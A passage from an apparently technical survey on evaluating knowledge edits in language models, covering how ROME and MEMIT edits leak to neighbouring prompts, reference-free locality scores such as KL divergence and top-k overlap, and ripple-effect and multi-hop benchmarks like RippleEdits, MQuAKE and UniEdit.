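Subtraction is only a rough correction, because a method that starts with a low score cannot fall as far. On GPT-2-medium, constrained fine-tuning has an excess of only 0.02, but it kept 40% of its original score while the unedited model kept 61%. On GPT-J, the unedited model kept 76%, constrained fine-tuning 68%, MEMIT 49% and ROME 42%, which is the same order that subtraction gives.

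Neighborhood magnitude measures how strong the effect is. For ROME, it fell from 0.05 to −0.12 on GPT-J and from 0.04 to −0.38 on GPT-2 XL. The negative values mean that the edit's answer became more likely on average than the correct one. Magnitude did not fall for either unedited model.

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the unedited and edited models on each prompt, which catches changes in other words, such as "Vatican" after the Louvre edit. On GPT-J, adding the edit statement multiplied this divergence by about 5 for ROME, 11 for MEMIT and 1.6 for constrained fine-tuning. The printed values are around 0.00001, which is too small to fit the large shifts in probability if they are sums over the whole vocabulary. They may be averages over its roughly 50,000 tokens, so the ratios are easier to interpret. MEMIT has the largest ratio because its divergence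 was the lowest without the edit statement, and even with the statement it was only about half of ROME's. The unedited and edited models process the same text, so recency bias that they share can't account for the increase.

### Why mentioning the Louvre brings up Rome

The leak follows from how ROME chooses the new value $m$, the vector that the edited layer will output at the last token of "Louvre". ROME looks for the $m$ that minimizes

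$$\mathcal{L}(m) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log P_m(\text{Rome} \mid x_j + p) \;+\; \mu\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_m(\cdot \mid p') \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

Here $P_m$ is the model with $m$ substituted at that token, $p$ is "The Louvre is in", and each $x_j$ is a short random text placed before $p$. Minimizing the sum makes "Rome" likely after $p$, whatever text comes first. The KL term, with weight $\mu$, uses the prompt $p'$, "The Louvre is a", to preserve the model's predictions about what kind of thing the Louvre is.

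This objective includes no text that mentions the Louvre and then turns to another topic. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains that in a model that processes text from left to right, the tokens of the subject's name carry no information about the words after them. So the edited layer outputs $m$ at "Louvre" whether the next words are "is in" or the text goes on to Obama's birth. Attention in later layers can then carry this output to positions where the model is predicting a place and make "Rome" more likely there.

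This also explains why the edit seemed to have little effect on the original neighborhood prompts. A prompt that mentions only Montesquieu uses his key, which partly overlaps with Darrieux's, so the edit shifts the output only a little. CounterFact+ adds Darrieux's name to the prompt, which makes the edited layer produce the new value in full.

Diffusion language models fill in masked words using context on both sides, so their subject tokens do receive information about the relation. An edit could therefore in principle depend on the question as well as the subject, but that doesn't establish that such models leak less.

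Models also assign unusually high probabilities to edited facts. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) found average probabilities of 98% to 99% for facts edited in with AlphaEdit or EMMET, a related method. By comparison, Meng and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL assigns the correct answer an average probability of only 27% on facts it gets right.

Two later studies looked inside edited models for the cause. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Path Alignment*, made 100 edits each to GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-7B. They used the noise-and-restore procedure from the ROME work to measure how much each part of the prompt contributes to the answer. After an edit, the contribution from the end of the subject's name grew far more than the contribution from the relation. They describe the result as a shortcut from the subject straight to the new answer:

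$$P^*(o_{\text{new}} \mid s, r) \approx P^*(o_{\text{new}} \mid s)$$

Once the Louvre appears in a prompt, the probability of "Rome" hardly depends on what is being asked about it. The measurements concern prompts about the edited fact itself, but such a shortcut would make the edit more likely to leak into other sentences.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, traced the effect to the end of the prompt in GPT-J. They ran CounterFact+-style prompts through a ROME-edited model and copied some of its internal outputs into the unedited model. Copying the attention outputs from six middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 3.74 percentage points, compared with 5.26 points for the whole edit. The wrong answer was more likely when attention to the last token of the edited subject had changed more,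 with a correlation of 0.55. When they replaced the edited model's attention weights in ten consecutive layers with the unedited model's, the probability of the wrong answer fell by 54% on one kind of test and 90% on another. This intervention is stronger evidence than the correlation because it shows that restoring the old attention pattern removes much of the leak.

### What later tests confirmed and changed

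Wang and colleagues repeated the CounterFact+ test on other models and included the unedited models for comparison. So did Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*. The table gives neighborhood scores, in percent, for prompts preceded by the edit statement.

| Model | Tested by | Unedited | Constrained fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
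| GPT-2 XL | Zhang and colleagues | 55 | 40 | 15 | 21 |
| GPT-J | Zhang and colleagues | 65 | 56 | 33 | 39 |
| Llama 2 7B | Zhang and colleagues | 58 | 53 | 47 | 25 |
| Llama 3 8B | Wang and colleagues | 64 | | 52 | 31 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | Wang and colleagues | 58 | | 9 | 16 |

The GPT-J results almost match the original ones, and every edited model scores below its unedited version. ROME leaks more than MEMIT on the GPT models but much less on the two Llama models, so a ranking of editing methods on one model may not hold on another. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues had found tentative signs that the problem shrinks as models grow, though they warned that larger unedited models do better on these prompts anyway. But GPT-NeoX-20B, the largest model in the table, has the lowest scores for both ROME and MEMIT.

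The apparent success of constrained fine-tuning on CounterFact+ doesn't show that fine-tuning is a safer way to make an edit that works, because weak edits have less effect to leak into prompts about similar subjects. Zhang and colleagues found that constrained fine-tuning's edits on GPT-J carried over to only 45% of rephrasings, compared with 99% for ROME. On Llama 2 the figure was 22%, barely above the unedited model's 15%. Relaxing the limit on weight changes improved the paraphrase score but worsened the leak. With no limit, fine-tuning reached 98% on rephrasings in GPT-J, but its neighborhood score with the edit statement in front fell to 5%.

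Zhang and colleagues also changed MEMIT's training examples. Adding rephrasings of the edit raised the paraphrase score but made the leak worse, while adding unrelated facts about the same subject reduced it. This fits the explanation from ROME's objective. Training on more rephrasings strengthens the link between the subject and the new answer, while training on other facts about the subject penalizes a value that produces that answer for every prompt.

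Several methods try to reduce the leak. Wang and colleagues add a penalty during editing when an attention head focuses on the edited subject more than any head in that layer did before the edit. For ROME on GPT-J, this raised the score on prompts preceded by the edit statement from 30% to 49%, but lowered the score on rephrasings by three points. On GPT-NeoX-20B, the score with the edit statement rose from 9% to 35%. Zhang and colleagues train the edit so that the edited model imitates an unedited one that has the new fact in its prompt, which raised ROME's score on GPT-J from 33% to 50%. These improvements are large, but the edited models still score well below the unedited ones.

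### How to run the test

A locality test should include prompts that mention the edited subject, because otherwise the text may never activate the edited key. The CounterFact+ prompts do this, but they also include the new answer. A sentence that mentions the Louvre but not Rome, followed by a question about Obama's birthplace, would show more clearly whether the subject alone is enough to cause the leak. Another option is to ask about the Louvre's other properties, such as its architect.

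Testers should always run the same prompts on the unedited model. Without that baseline, they would attribute the whole 0.25 drop for constrained fine-tuning on GPT-J to the edit, although 0.20 of it also occurs with no edit. They should also report the paraphrase score with the result, because a weak edit can otherwise look precise.

Recent work doesn't always take these precautions, including work that applies the old prompts to new methods. *RARE* (2026) tests an activation-steering method on 200 CounterFact records. To handle answers of different lengths, it averages the log-probability over each answer's tokens before comparing the old answer with the new one. To test locality, it uses one ordinary neighborhood prompt per record, which doesn't mention the edited subject. A steering vector that made "English" more likely whenever Darrieux's name appeared could therefore pass the locality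 test.

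## Comparing the edited model with the unedited one instead of an answer key

Even with well-chosen prompts, a locality test can miss damage if it scores the answers badly. In an invented example, an edit moves the Louvre to Rome, and the test then asks which city the Musée d'Orsay is in. The edit changes the model's next-token probabilities like this:

| | Paris | Rome | Vatican | All other tokens |
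|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| After the edit | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The prompt passes CounterFact's neighborhood test, which checks only that Paris is still more likely than Rome. But the model's most likely answer is now "Vatican". If the other tokens keep their individual probabilities, the KL divergence is

$$0.70\ln\frac{0.70}{0.30} + 0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.10} + 0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.40} \approx 0.45$$

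in nats, the unit that natural logarithms give.

The neighborhood test relies on an answer key, the reference answers stored in the test set. The alternative is to compare the edited model with the unedited one. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues did this by measuring KL divergence on neighborhood prompts. EasyEdit, a software library for editing, does it by counting how often the two models give the same output. *CounterMoral* (2026), which tests edits to moral judgments, reports that EasyEdit's locality formula hid differences between editing methods, and uses the absolute difference in token probabilities instead. In their 2026 study of locality scores, Liu and colleagues argue in detail for dropping the answer key altogether.

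### Three faults of answer keys

Their argument covers the neighborhood score and two others. Exact match requires the model to generate the stored answer token for token. For token accuracy, the usual zsRE score, the tester supplies the stored answer and counts how many of its tokens the model ranks first, given the question and the earlier tokens of the answer. Liu and colleagues find three faults:

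1. The stored answer may not be the one the unedited model would give. The model may hold a different belief, or it may word the same answer differently, such as "MIT" for "Massachusetts Institute of Technology".
2. A model can get credit for the wording of an answer alone. Once the tester has supplied "Massachusetts", the model is likely to predict "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was.
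3. Counting answers as right or wrong is too coarse, because an edit can shift probabilities by any amount.

To see how often the first two problems occur, they asked an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 locality questions from each test set. They then used gpt-5-nano to judge whether Llama's answers agreed with the stored ones.

| Unedited model | zsRE, agrees | zsRE, disagrees | CounterFact, agrees | CounterFact, disagrees |
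|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of questions | 33% | 67% | 51% | 49% |
| Exact match | 0.5 | 0.0 | 35.7 | 0.0 |
| Token accuracy | 40.6 | 37.6 | | |
| Neighborhood score | | | 97.6 | 81.2 |

On zsRE, the model agreed with the answer key on only a third of the questions, and even on those its exact-match score was 0.5%. Format may explain much of this, since a model that begins its reply with "The actor was" fails at the first token even if it then names the right actor. Token accuracy was almost the same whether or not the model knew the fact, so it is a poor measure of what an edit has preserved.

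The CounterFact result is less damaging. A model can give a wrong answer and still assign the right one a higher probability than the particular false answer in the test, so a neighborhood score of 81.2% on facts that the model gets wrong need not come from wording.

### Measuring the change directly

Liu and colleagues propose to score locality as the distance between the two models' outputs. They use the next-token distribution at the last token of the prompt, before any of the answer appears, so the model can't get credit for completing a phrase that the tester supplied. One of their scores is the KL divergence. It has no upper limit, which makes it hard to interpret, so they add a percentage called top-k overlap:

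$$\mathrm{overlap}_k(x) = \frac{|T_k(x) \cap T_k^*(x)|}{k}$$

Here $T_k(x)$ is the set of the $k$ most likely next tokens after prompt $x$ under the unedited model, and $T_k^*(x)$ is the corresponding set for the edited model. The unedited model scores 100% by definition.

In the museum example, top-1 overlap is zero because "Vatican" has replaced "Paris". If no other token has a probability above 0.05, the same three tokens are still the most likely, so top-3 overlap is 100%. Liu and colleagues describe $k$ as a way to adjust the test's strictness, but a larger $k$ does not consistently make the test stricter or more lenient. After 2,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 3, top-5 overlap was slightly lower than top-1 overlap on CounterFact (74.8% against 76.8%) and much higher on zsRE (66.6% against 46.0%).

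### Turning the protection up and down

A good locality score should get worse as edits disturb more of the model. Liu and colleagues tested this by varying $\lambda$, the weight that MEMIT gives to protecting other keys. They made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 at each of five settings, from 100 times the usual value to a hundredth of it. The second column gives the average size at layer 7 of $\Delta k_j$, the shift in the output for other keys.

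| $\lambda$ | Shift | Exact match | Neighborhood score | KL divergence | Top-1 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0 | 21.3 | 89.3 | 0 | 100 |
| 1,500,000 | 0.00017 | 22.2 | 89.7 | 0.015 | 95.4 |
| 150,000 | 0.006 | 23.8 | 89.2 | 0.127 | 86.5 |
| 15,000 (usual) | 0.096 | 23.4 | 87.7 | 0.431 | 76.8 |
| 1,500 | 0.297 | 23.1 | 87.2 | 0.539 | 74.3 |
| 150 | 0.356 | 23.0 | 87.1 | 0.552 | 74.1 |

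The shift grew about 2,000-fold from the strongest protection to the weakest, and top-1 overlap fell from 95.4% to 74.1%. Each of the two answer-key scores varied by only about 2.5 points, even with the unedited model included. Someone who relied on those scores would conclude that weakening the protection does almost no harm.

The neighborhood score still put the settings in nearly the right order. Liu and colleagues measure agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Ignoring the sign, agreement with the size of the shift was 0.87 for the neighborhood score and 1.00 for KL divergence and top-k overlap. The neighborhood score's near-constant value is partly specific to Llama 3, since the score varied more on the other two models they tried, by 9.4 points on GPT-2 XL and 17.3 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

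The zsRE results are stronger evidence against using answer keys. On Llama 3, token accuracy rose from 38.5% in the unedited model to 42.9% under the weakest protection, while top-1 overlap fell to 29.4%. Liu and colleagues report a rank agreement of 0.60 for token accuracy but omit the sign, which hides the fact that locality scores generally improved as the edits disturbed the model more. The 2,000 question-and-answer edits may also have taught the model to reply with a bare name, which is the format of the answer key.

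### Ranking editors

Liu and colleagues then compared ten editing methods on Llama 3 and nine of them on the other two models. They assume that a method's tendency to disturb other facts is similar across test sets, so a sound score should rank the methods similarly on CounterFact and zsRE. The table gives the average rank agreement between the two test sets.

| Model | Answer-key scores | KL divergence and top-k overlap |
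|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −0.18 | 0.72 |

This comparison is somewhat biased against the answer-key scores. On Llama 3, their average of 0.10 combines 0.28 for exact match with −0.09 for the neighborhood score on CounterFact paired with token accuracy on zsRE. There is less reason to expect two different scores to agree. But exact match is the same score on both test sets, and its 0.28 is still far below the 0.75 to 0.97 of the new scores.

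The editor RLEdit is an extreme case. After its zsRE edits, top-1 overlap was 1.65%, meaning the most likely next token had changed on more than 98% of the prompts. Yet token accuracy was 36.7%, close to the unedited model's 38.6%, which on its own suggests almost no damage. The new scores can also mislead if read alone. WISE had the highest top-1 overlap on CounterFact, 97.7%, but its efficacy was only 18.0%, compared with 7.6% for the unedited model, so it preserved other facts mainly by failing to edit.

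The choice of score also changes the comparison between AlphaEdit and MEMIT. AlphaEdit's updates should leave other keys unaffected, so we would expect it to have better locality than MEMIT.

| Llama 3, 2,000 edits | AlphaEdit | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, neighborhood score | 87.2 | 87.7 |
| CounterFact, top-1 overlap | 71.2 | 76.8 |
| CounterFact, KL divergence | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| zsRE, token accuracy | 45.3 | 43.3 |
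| zsRE, top-1 overlap | 32.6 | 46.0 |
| zsRE, KL divergence | 0.92 | 0.59 |

When scored against the answer keys, MEMIT and AlphaEdit are about level on CounterFact, and AlphaEdit is ahead on zsRE. When compared with the unedited model, MEMIT is ahead on both. Liu and colleagues attribute this to AlphaEdit's protection being only approximate. AlphaEdit's efficacy was also slightly lower than MEMIT's, so it did not gain stronger edits in exchange. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* found almost the same gap with 200 edits from each test set. Top-1 overlap was 71.4% for AlphaEdit and 77.4% for MEMIT on CounterFact, and 32.4% and 45.1% on zsRE. On GPT-2 XL, however, the two methods were nearly tied on CounterFact, and AlphaEdit was ahead on zsRE, with 73.0% against 70.6%.

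Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) found in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* that even with the same answer key, the ranking of editors can change depending on how the key is used. They scored four editors on CounterFact's questions with GPT-J. MEMIT came first when they compared the probabilities of two candidate answers, third when they searched generated text for the answer, and last when they used token accuracy.

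### Position, wording and the choice of yardstick

Liu and colleagues concede that the last token of the prompt doesn't capture everything about an answer. If both models begin their replies with "The", top-1 overlap is perfect even when they then name different cities.

*KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) measured KL divergence at more positions, after 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3. On unrelated prompts, AlphaEdit changed the predictions within the prompt more than LocFT-BF, a fine-tuning method, did (3.5 against 2.5), but it changed them less at the positions where the model predicts the answer (4.8 against 10.1). Which method looks more local therefore depends on where KL divergence is measured.

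The new scores also penalize harmless rewording. If the unedited model starts an answer with "MIT" and the edited one starts it with "Massachusetts", top-1 overlap is zero even though the answer is the same. Liu and colleagues raise the same objection to exact match. Their scores solve the problem for the unedited model, because its own wording is now the standard, but the edited model is still marked down for using a synonym. If zsRE edits do teach a shorter style of reply, some of the fall in top-1 overlap on zsRE comes from that style rather than from lost knowledge.

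This makes the experiment with $\lambda$ less conclusive than it looks. The reference measure, $\|\Delta k_j\|$, is how far an edit moves the output of an inner layer, while KL divergence and top-k overlap measure how far it moves the final output. Agreement between them is expected and doesn't establish that the changes would matter to a user. The nearly constant neighborhood score on Llama 3 might mean that the score is insensitive, or that most of the neighboring facts survived. Deciding between these explanations would require checking whether the edited and unedited models' full answers mean the same thing. Liu and colleagues already used gpt-5-nano to compare answers with the answer key, and the same procedure could compare the two models' answers with each other.

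Another way to compare the models is by how uncertain they are. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification*, vary the meaning of prompts in a structured way and measure how much an edit increases the model's uncertainty. Uncertainty consistently increased under methods that change a model's weights, and conventional tests of single edits can miss this damage.

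### Sampling around a fact instead of listing prompts

Dropping the answer key still leaves the tester with a fixed list of prompts, and an edit may do its damage elsewhere. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Edits*, built EVK-Bench to generate test inputs without anyone having to write them. It works on embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter a model's first layer:

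1. Take a CounterFact edit prompt, such as one for "The Louvre is in", and look up the embedding of each token.
2. Add random Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.3, to the embeddings of the subject, of the relation, or of the whole prompt.
3. Run the result through the unedited and edited models, and record the final hidden state at the last token from each, $h$ and $h^*$.
4. Compute their cosine similarity, $h \cdot h^* / (\|h\|\,\|h^*\|)$, which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction.

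The average over 6,000 such inputs, multiplied by 100, is the embedding stability. A companion score, text stability, applies the same calculation to 5,000 ordinary text prompts that relate to the edited facts but have no single right answer. These are the results on Llama 3 after 1,000 edits, which most of the methods made in successive batches of 100:

| Method | Neighborhood score | Embedding stability | Text stability |
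|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 90.0 | 100 | 100 |
| ROME | 45.2 | 52.1 | 50.6 |
| PRUNE | 56.2 | 74.1 | 64.6 |
| MEMIT | 70.1 | 83.7 | 71.4 |
| RECT | 70.7 | 83.8 | 72.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 77.2 | 83.3 | 74.0 |

Liu, Chen and colleagues conclude that conventional tests may overestimate how robust editing methods are, because methods with efficacy above 90% have stability scores below 90. But the stability scores are cosine similarities, which are on a different scale from success rates, so that comparison means little. The rankings of the methods are more informative, and they mostly match those from the neighborhood score. Text stability ranks the five methods in the same order as the neighborhood score on all three models tested. Embedding stability does so on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and on Llama 3 the only difference is that AlphaEdit drops from first to third.

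In the table, AlphaEdit leads MEMIT by seven points on the neighborhood score and by almost three on text stability, and it trails by less than half a point on embedding stability. The 2026 study of locality scores found MEMIT ahead, but it made all 2,000 edits in a single batch to isolate the effect of $\lambda$. AlphaEdit's protection may matter more when edits accumulate, although the two studies also differ in their scores and number of edits.

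It is unclear what a noised prompt means. With little noise, it is close to a rephrasing of the edit prompt, so the edited model should answer differently from the unedited one. With a lot of noise, it may not resemble any sentence a user could type. Embedding stability counts every change against the edit in both cases. The main results average the three kinds of noise together, but separate results would be more useful. When the noise affects only the relation, the subject's name stays intact, so low stability could reveal the leak in which merely mentioning the Louvre makes the model bring up Rome.

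Training on the noised inputs gives the best evidence that they are relevant to real text. Liu, Chen and colleagues added a penalty to AlphaEdit for changing the model's predictions on noised versions of the edit prompt. On Llama 3, the score on real neighborhood prompts rose from 77.2 to 80.0, while success on rephrasings fell from 91.8% to 90.4%.

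## Testing the facts that follow from the edit

Comparing an edited model with the unedited one works only where the edit should change nothing. If an edit records Messi's transfer to a club in another league, the answer to "Which league does Messi play in?" should change too. Tests of implied facts therefore need a key of new answers, which someone has to work out.

Researchers usually derive these answers from a knowledge graph, most often Wikidata. A knowledge graph is a large collection of triples in which the object of one triple can be the subject of another. Suppose an edit changes Messi's club to Inter Miami, and the graph contains the triple (Inter Miami, league, Major League Soccer). A program can join the edited triple to this one at "Inter Miami", use a template to produce the prompt "The league of the club that Lionel Messi plays for is", and store "Major League Soccer" as the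 answer. It can do the same for thousands of edits. The program stores a definite answer even when it is debatable whether the joined fact follows from the edit, as with Messi's residence.

### Six kinds of question around one edit

Cohen and colleagues define ripple effects in terms of such a graph. Let $\mathcal{K}$ be all the triples a model holds and $\delta$ an edit. The ripple effect $\mathcal{R}(\delta)$ is the set of triples the model would have to add, change or delete for $\mathcal{K}$ to describe the world after the edit. They call the size of this set, $|\mathcal{R}(\delta)|$, the edit's severity. Because the set can be very large, their test set, RippleEdits, covers only facts within two steps of the edit's subject or object.

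The abstract gives the size of RippleEdits as 5,000 edits, but the statistics table lists 4,000. These are the 2,000 recent changes, 1,000 edits to random facts, and 1,000 edits to facts about popular subjects, whose Wikipedia pages are among the most viewed. Cohen and colleagues made the random and popular edits false by replacing each fact's object with another that has the same relation elsewhere in Wikidata. For example, they changed Bill Gates's spouse to Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina.

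An edit comes with roughly 19 to 27 questions on average, grouped under six criteria. The table illustrates the criteria with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Criterion | Fact tested | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Carminowe's siblings | now include Prince |
| Compositionality I | professions of Prince's siblings | now include Carminowe's profession |
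| Compositionality II | siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince | now include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | siblings of Prince Roger Nelson, Prince's full name | now include Carminowe |
| Preservation | Prince's other siblings | still include Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother | as before |

The two compositionality criteria differ in where the edited fact sits in the chain. With $e$ for the edited subject, $r$ for the edited relation and $o^*$ for the new object, the chains are

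$$\text{I:}\;\; e \xrightarrow{\;r\;} o^* \xrightarrow{\;r'\;} z \qquad\qquad \text{II:}\;\; z \xrightarrow{\;r'\;} e \xrightarrow{\;r\;} o^*$$

For Messi's transfer, a type I question is which league his club plays in, and a type II question might be which club Argentina's captain plays for.

A program can generate these chains by walking through the graph, but logical generalization needs rules. Cohen and colleagues chose 54 relations and listed by hand which other relations depend on each. For example, changing a person's mother affects who their siblings, aunts and uncles are. A rule then computes the new answer, such as listing the new mother's other children as the person's siblings. If a relation is not listed as dependent on the edited one, the subject's facts with that relation become relation-specificity questions.

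The hand-written lists therefore determine what should change, and the right choice isn't always clear. In the Prince example, his mother should stay the same when he gains a new sibling. But under one of Cohen and colleagues' rules for sibling edits, a person has the same mother as their sibling, so Carminowe's mother would become Prince's mother too. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) discusses the same ambiguity with fathers. If an edit makes two people siblings, either could take on the other's father, depending on which family adopted whom.

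Cohen and colleagues checked 200 random questions by hand and judged all of them sound, meaning that the answer is the right type of thing. The check rules out questions such as one about the capital of Hillary Clinton, but it doesn't establish that the expected answer follows from the edit.

### Which edits and questions count

Cohen and colleagues exclude questions that the model could not answer before the edit and every edit that failed on its own prompt. For GPT-J, these two filters left about 800 of the 2,000 recent edits and a third of the questions. They also make methods harder to compare, because each method fails on different edits and is therefore scored on a different subset. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), between 18 and 99 of 100 edits to popular subjects passed the filter, depending on the model and the editing method. The two methods compared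 had identical logical generalization on the facts that both had edited successfully, but there were only eight or nine such facts per model.

### What RippleEdits showed in 2023

Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND, along with an in-context baseline that introduces the new fact with "Imagine that". The model could generate up to 20 tokens, and an answer counted as correct if any name for the right object appeared in them.

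They summarize the results for weight edits as average accuracies of 38% to 66%, although one entry in their tables, ROME on GPT-NeoX-20B with recent facts, reaches 71%. In-context editing did much better. On the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA, it beat ROME by 29 points on average across the three subsets. These are the LLaMA results for popular subjects:

| Criterion | ROME | In-context editing |
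|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 22.0 | 57.2 |
| Compositionality I | 37.4 | 85.1 |
| Compositionality II | 16.2 | 67.6 |
| Subject aliasing | 100 | 100 |
| Preservation | 100 | 100 |
| Relation specificity | 20.6 | 78.0 |
| Average | 49.4 | 81.3 |

The averages make ROME look better than it was on most criteria. Excluding the aliasing and preservation scores, its average drops to 24%, compared with 72% for in-context editing. Alias scores were at least 86.8% for every model and method, so an edit made under one name for a subject usually works under its other names. The preservation scores are less trustworthy, because RippleEdits has only about one preservation question for every two edits. ROME's preservation score on LLaMA was 100% for popular subjects but 17.8% for random ones.

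ROME on GPT-J scored 53.8% on logical generalization for random subjects and only 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that edits to popular subjects are harder because more facts have to change. Popular subjects have about 115 Wikidata triples on average, compared with 13 for random ones. The filters may also contribute, since they kept 76% of the questions about popular subjects and 34% of those about random ones.

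ROME's scores rose with model size, but with in-context editing, LLaMA scored about as well on recent and popular facts as GPT-3, which is 25 times larger.

When an edit failed to spread, the model usually abstained or gave a new wrong answer instead of keeping its old one. Cohen and colleagues classified 200 failures for each of ROME and in-context editing on three models. With ROME, LLaMA gave its old answer in 20.5% of failures, abstained with answers such as "unknown" in 45%, and gave a wrong object or unrelated text in 34.5%. Abstentions and new wrong answers made up at least 68% of failures in all six combinations of method and model. This share is somewhat inflated if the samples included relation-specificity questions, where the old answer is correct and can't be a failure.

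Abstentions are also hard to interpret. On 100 logical-generalization questions, GPT-3 abstained 49% of the time and LLaMA 28%, which may explain why GPT-3 scored lower on that criterion. When an edit doesn't determine the answer, "unknown" may be the most reasonable reply, but RippleEdits counts it as an error.

### Damage to other facts about the same subject

The relation-specificity results are the most worrying for locality. Averaged over the three subsets, GPT-2 XL still answered 34.4% of these questions correctly after MEND edits, 37.6% after ROME and 39.1% after MEMIT. The filter keeps only questions that the unedited model could answer, so the edits disrupted more than 60% of the tested facts about the edited subject. By contrast, ROME lowered the same model's neighborhood score for other subjects only from 78.1% to 75.4%.

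Part of this contrast comes from the scoring. The neighborhood score only checks which of two answers is more likely, while RippleEdits requires the model to generate the right one. But under the same requirement on LLaMA, in-context editing kept 78% of the facts about popular subjects and ROME kept 21%, so most of ROME's loss must have another cause. A likely cause is the mechanism behind the Louvre leak, since a question about Prince's mother contains the edited subject's name.

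Newer editing methods still have this problem. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* measured the share of nearby facts that GPT-J answered correctly before an edit and wrongly afterward, although the edit should not have affected them. The share averaged 64.7% across five editing methods. AlphaEdit had the highest, 71.2%, perhaps because the general sample of facts it protects includes few other facts about the edited subject.

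### Questions that take several steps

Another test set, *MQuAKE* (2023), uses longer chains and sometimes edits more than one link. In one example, the model must name the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. Before the edits, the chain runs from WALL-E to Andrew Stanton to Pixar to Emeryville. One edit makes James Watt the creator, and another moves the University of Glasgow, Watt's employer, to Beijing. To reach the new answer, "Beijing", the model must apply both edits and remember where Watt worked.

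The main part of the set has 9,218 items built from false edits, with chains of two to four facts. A smaller part, with 1,868 items, uses facts that really changed. Each item phrases its question three ways, and the model passes if it answers any of them correctly. Even by this lenient standard, GPT-J's accuracy fell from 40.5% on the old answers before editing to 7.4% on the new answers after ROME edits. Asking the edited model to reason step by step raised its accuracy, but it stayed far below the unedited model's.

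GPT-J could recall the individual facts in these chains, yet it failed on more than half of the questions before any edit. Some failures after an edit therefore reflect a general weakness at combining facts, but that weakness does not explain the 33-point drop.

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which part of a chain failed. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) tests each part separately on two-step *MQuAKE* questions. The edit changes the first fact in the chain in 240 items and the second in 359. For each item, the model answers a rephrased question about the edited fact, a question about the unedited fact, and the two-step question. A model that gets both single facts right but the two-step question wrong has failed to combine them. If it gets the unedited fact wrong, the edit may have had a side effect.

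*MQuAKE* also proposes MeLLo, which keeps edits in an external memory. The model breaks a question into steps, answers each one tentatively, and retrieves the most relevant edit to check whether it contradicts that answer. In the WALL-E example, the model would first find the new creator and then ask about that person's employer. The weights stay the same, so the edit doesn't need to spread inside the model.

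Testing such memories showed that some of the benchmark's stored answers were wrong. To save computation, researchers often use a sample of 3,000 *MQuAKE* items and store the edits for all of them together. Suppose another item moved the University of Glasgow to Paris. The memory would then contain two locations for the university, and an editor that retrieved the wrong one would fail the WALL-E question. Such conflicts arise only when an editor stores the edits for many items at once. *DeepEdit* (2024) found that they made the stored answers wrong for 998 of the 3,000 items. *MQuAKE*'s developers corrected the sample in 2024, and *MQuAKE-Remastered* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) audited the whole set.

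### Scores on newer models

UniEdit (2025) covers more kinds of fact, drawn from 25 domains. Chen and colleagues build its questions by starting from a Wikidata triple and randomly extending it into a chain of connected facts. A question tests whether the edit spreads if its chain contains the whole edited triple, and tests locality if the chain contains only part of the triple or none of it. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, then turns the chains into sentences.

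This rule is easy to automate but ignores logical connections between facts. As described, it could treat a question about Jack Depp's sister as a locality test after an edit that names Johnny Depp as Jack's father, even though that edit implies who his sister is.

These are the results on Llama 3.1 8B. The middle column combines rephrasings with implied facts.

| Method | Edited fact | Rephrasings and implied facts | Locality |
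|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 43.7 | 51.8 | 100 |
| ROME | 75.8 | 51.4 | 95.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 84.1 | 55.1 | 98.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 100 | 69.0 | 93.5 |
| SERAC | 99.0 | 83.7 | 84.3 |
| In-context editing | 93.5 | 89.5 | 80.8 |

UniEdit's edits are true facts, some of which the model already knows, so methods should be compared by their gain over the unedited model. On rephrasings and implied facts, ROME gained nothing and AlphaEdit only 3 points, while in-context editing gained 38. The two methods that scored highest on these questions also had the lowest locality in the table. SERAC's lead comes partly from having trained on similar edits. Its score on these questions fell considerably when Chen and colleagues limited its training to five domains.

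More complicated questions generally lowered the scores for spread but not for locality. Chen and colleagues suggest that a longer locality question has less in common with the edit and so is less likely to trigger it, which would make the locality test easier to pass.

An editor may also fail to spread an edit because nobody told it the consequences. ChainEdit, the method of Dong and colleagues, adds them in four steps:

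1. For each relation, look through Wikidata for other paths that often connect the same subjects and objects. A person's father's spouse, for instance, is often the person's mother.
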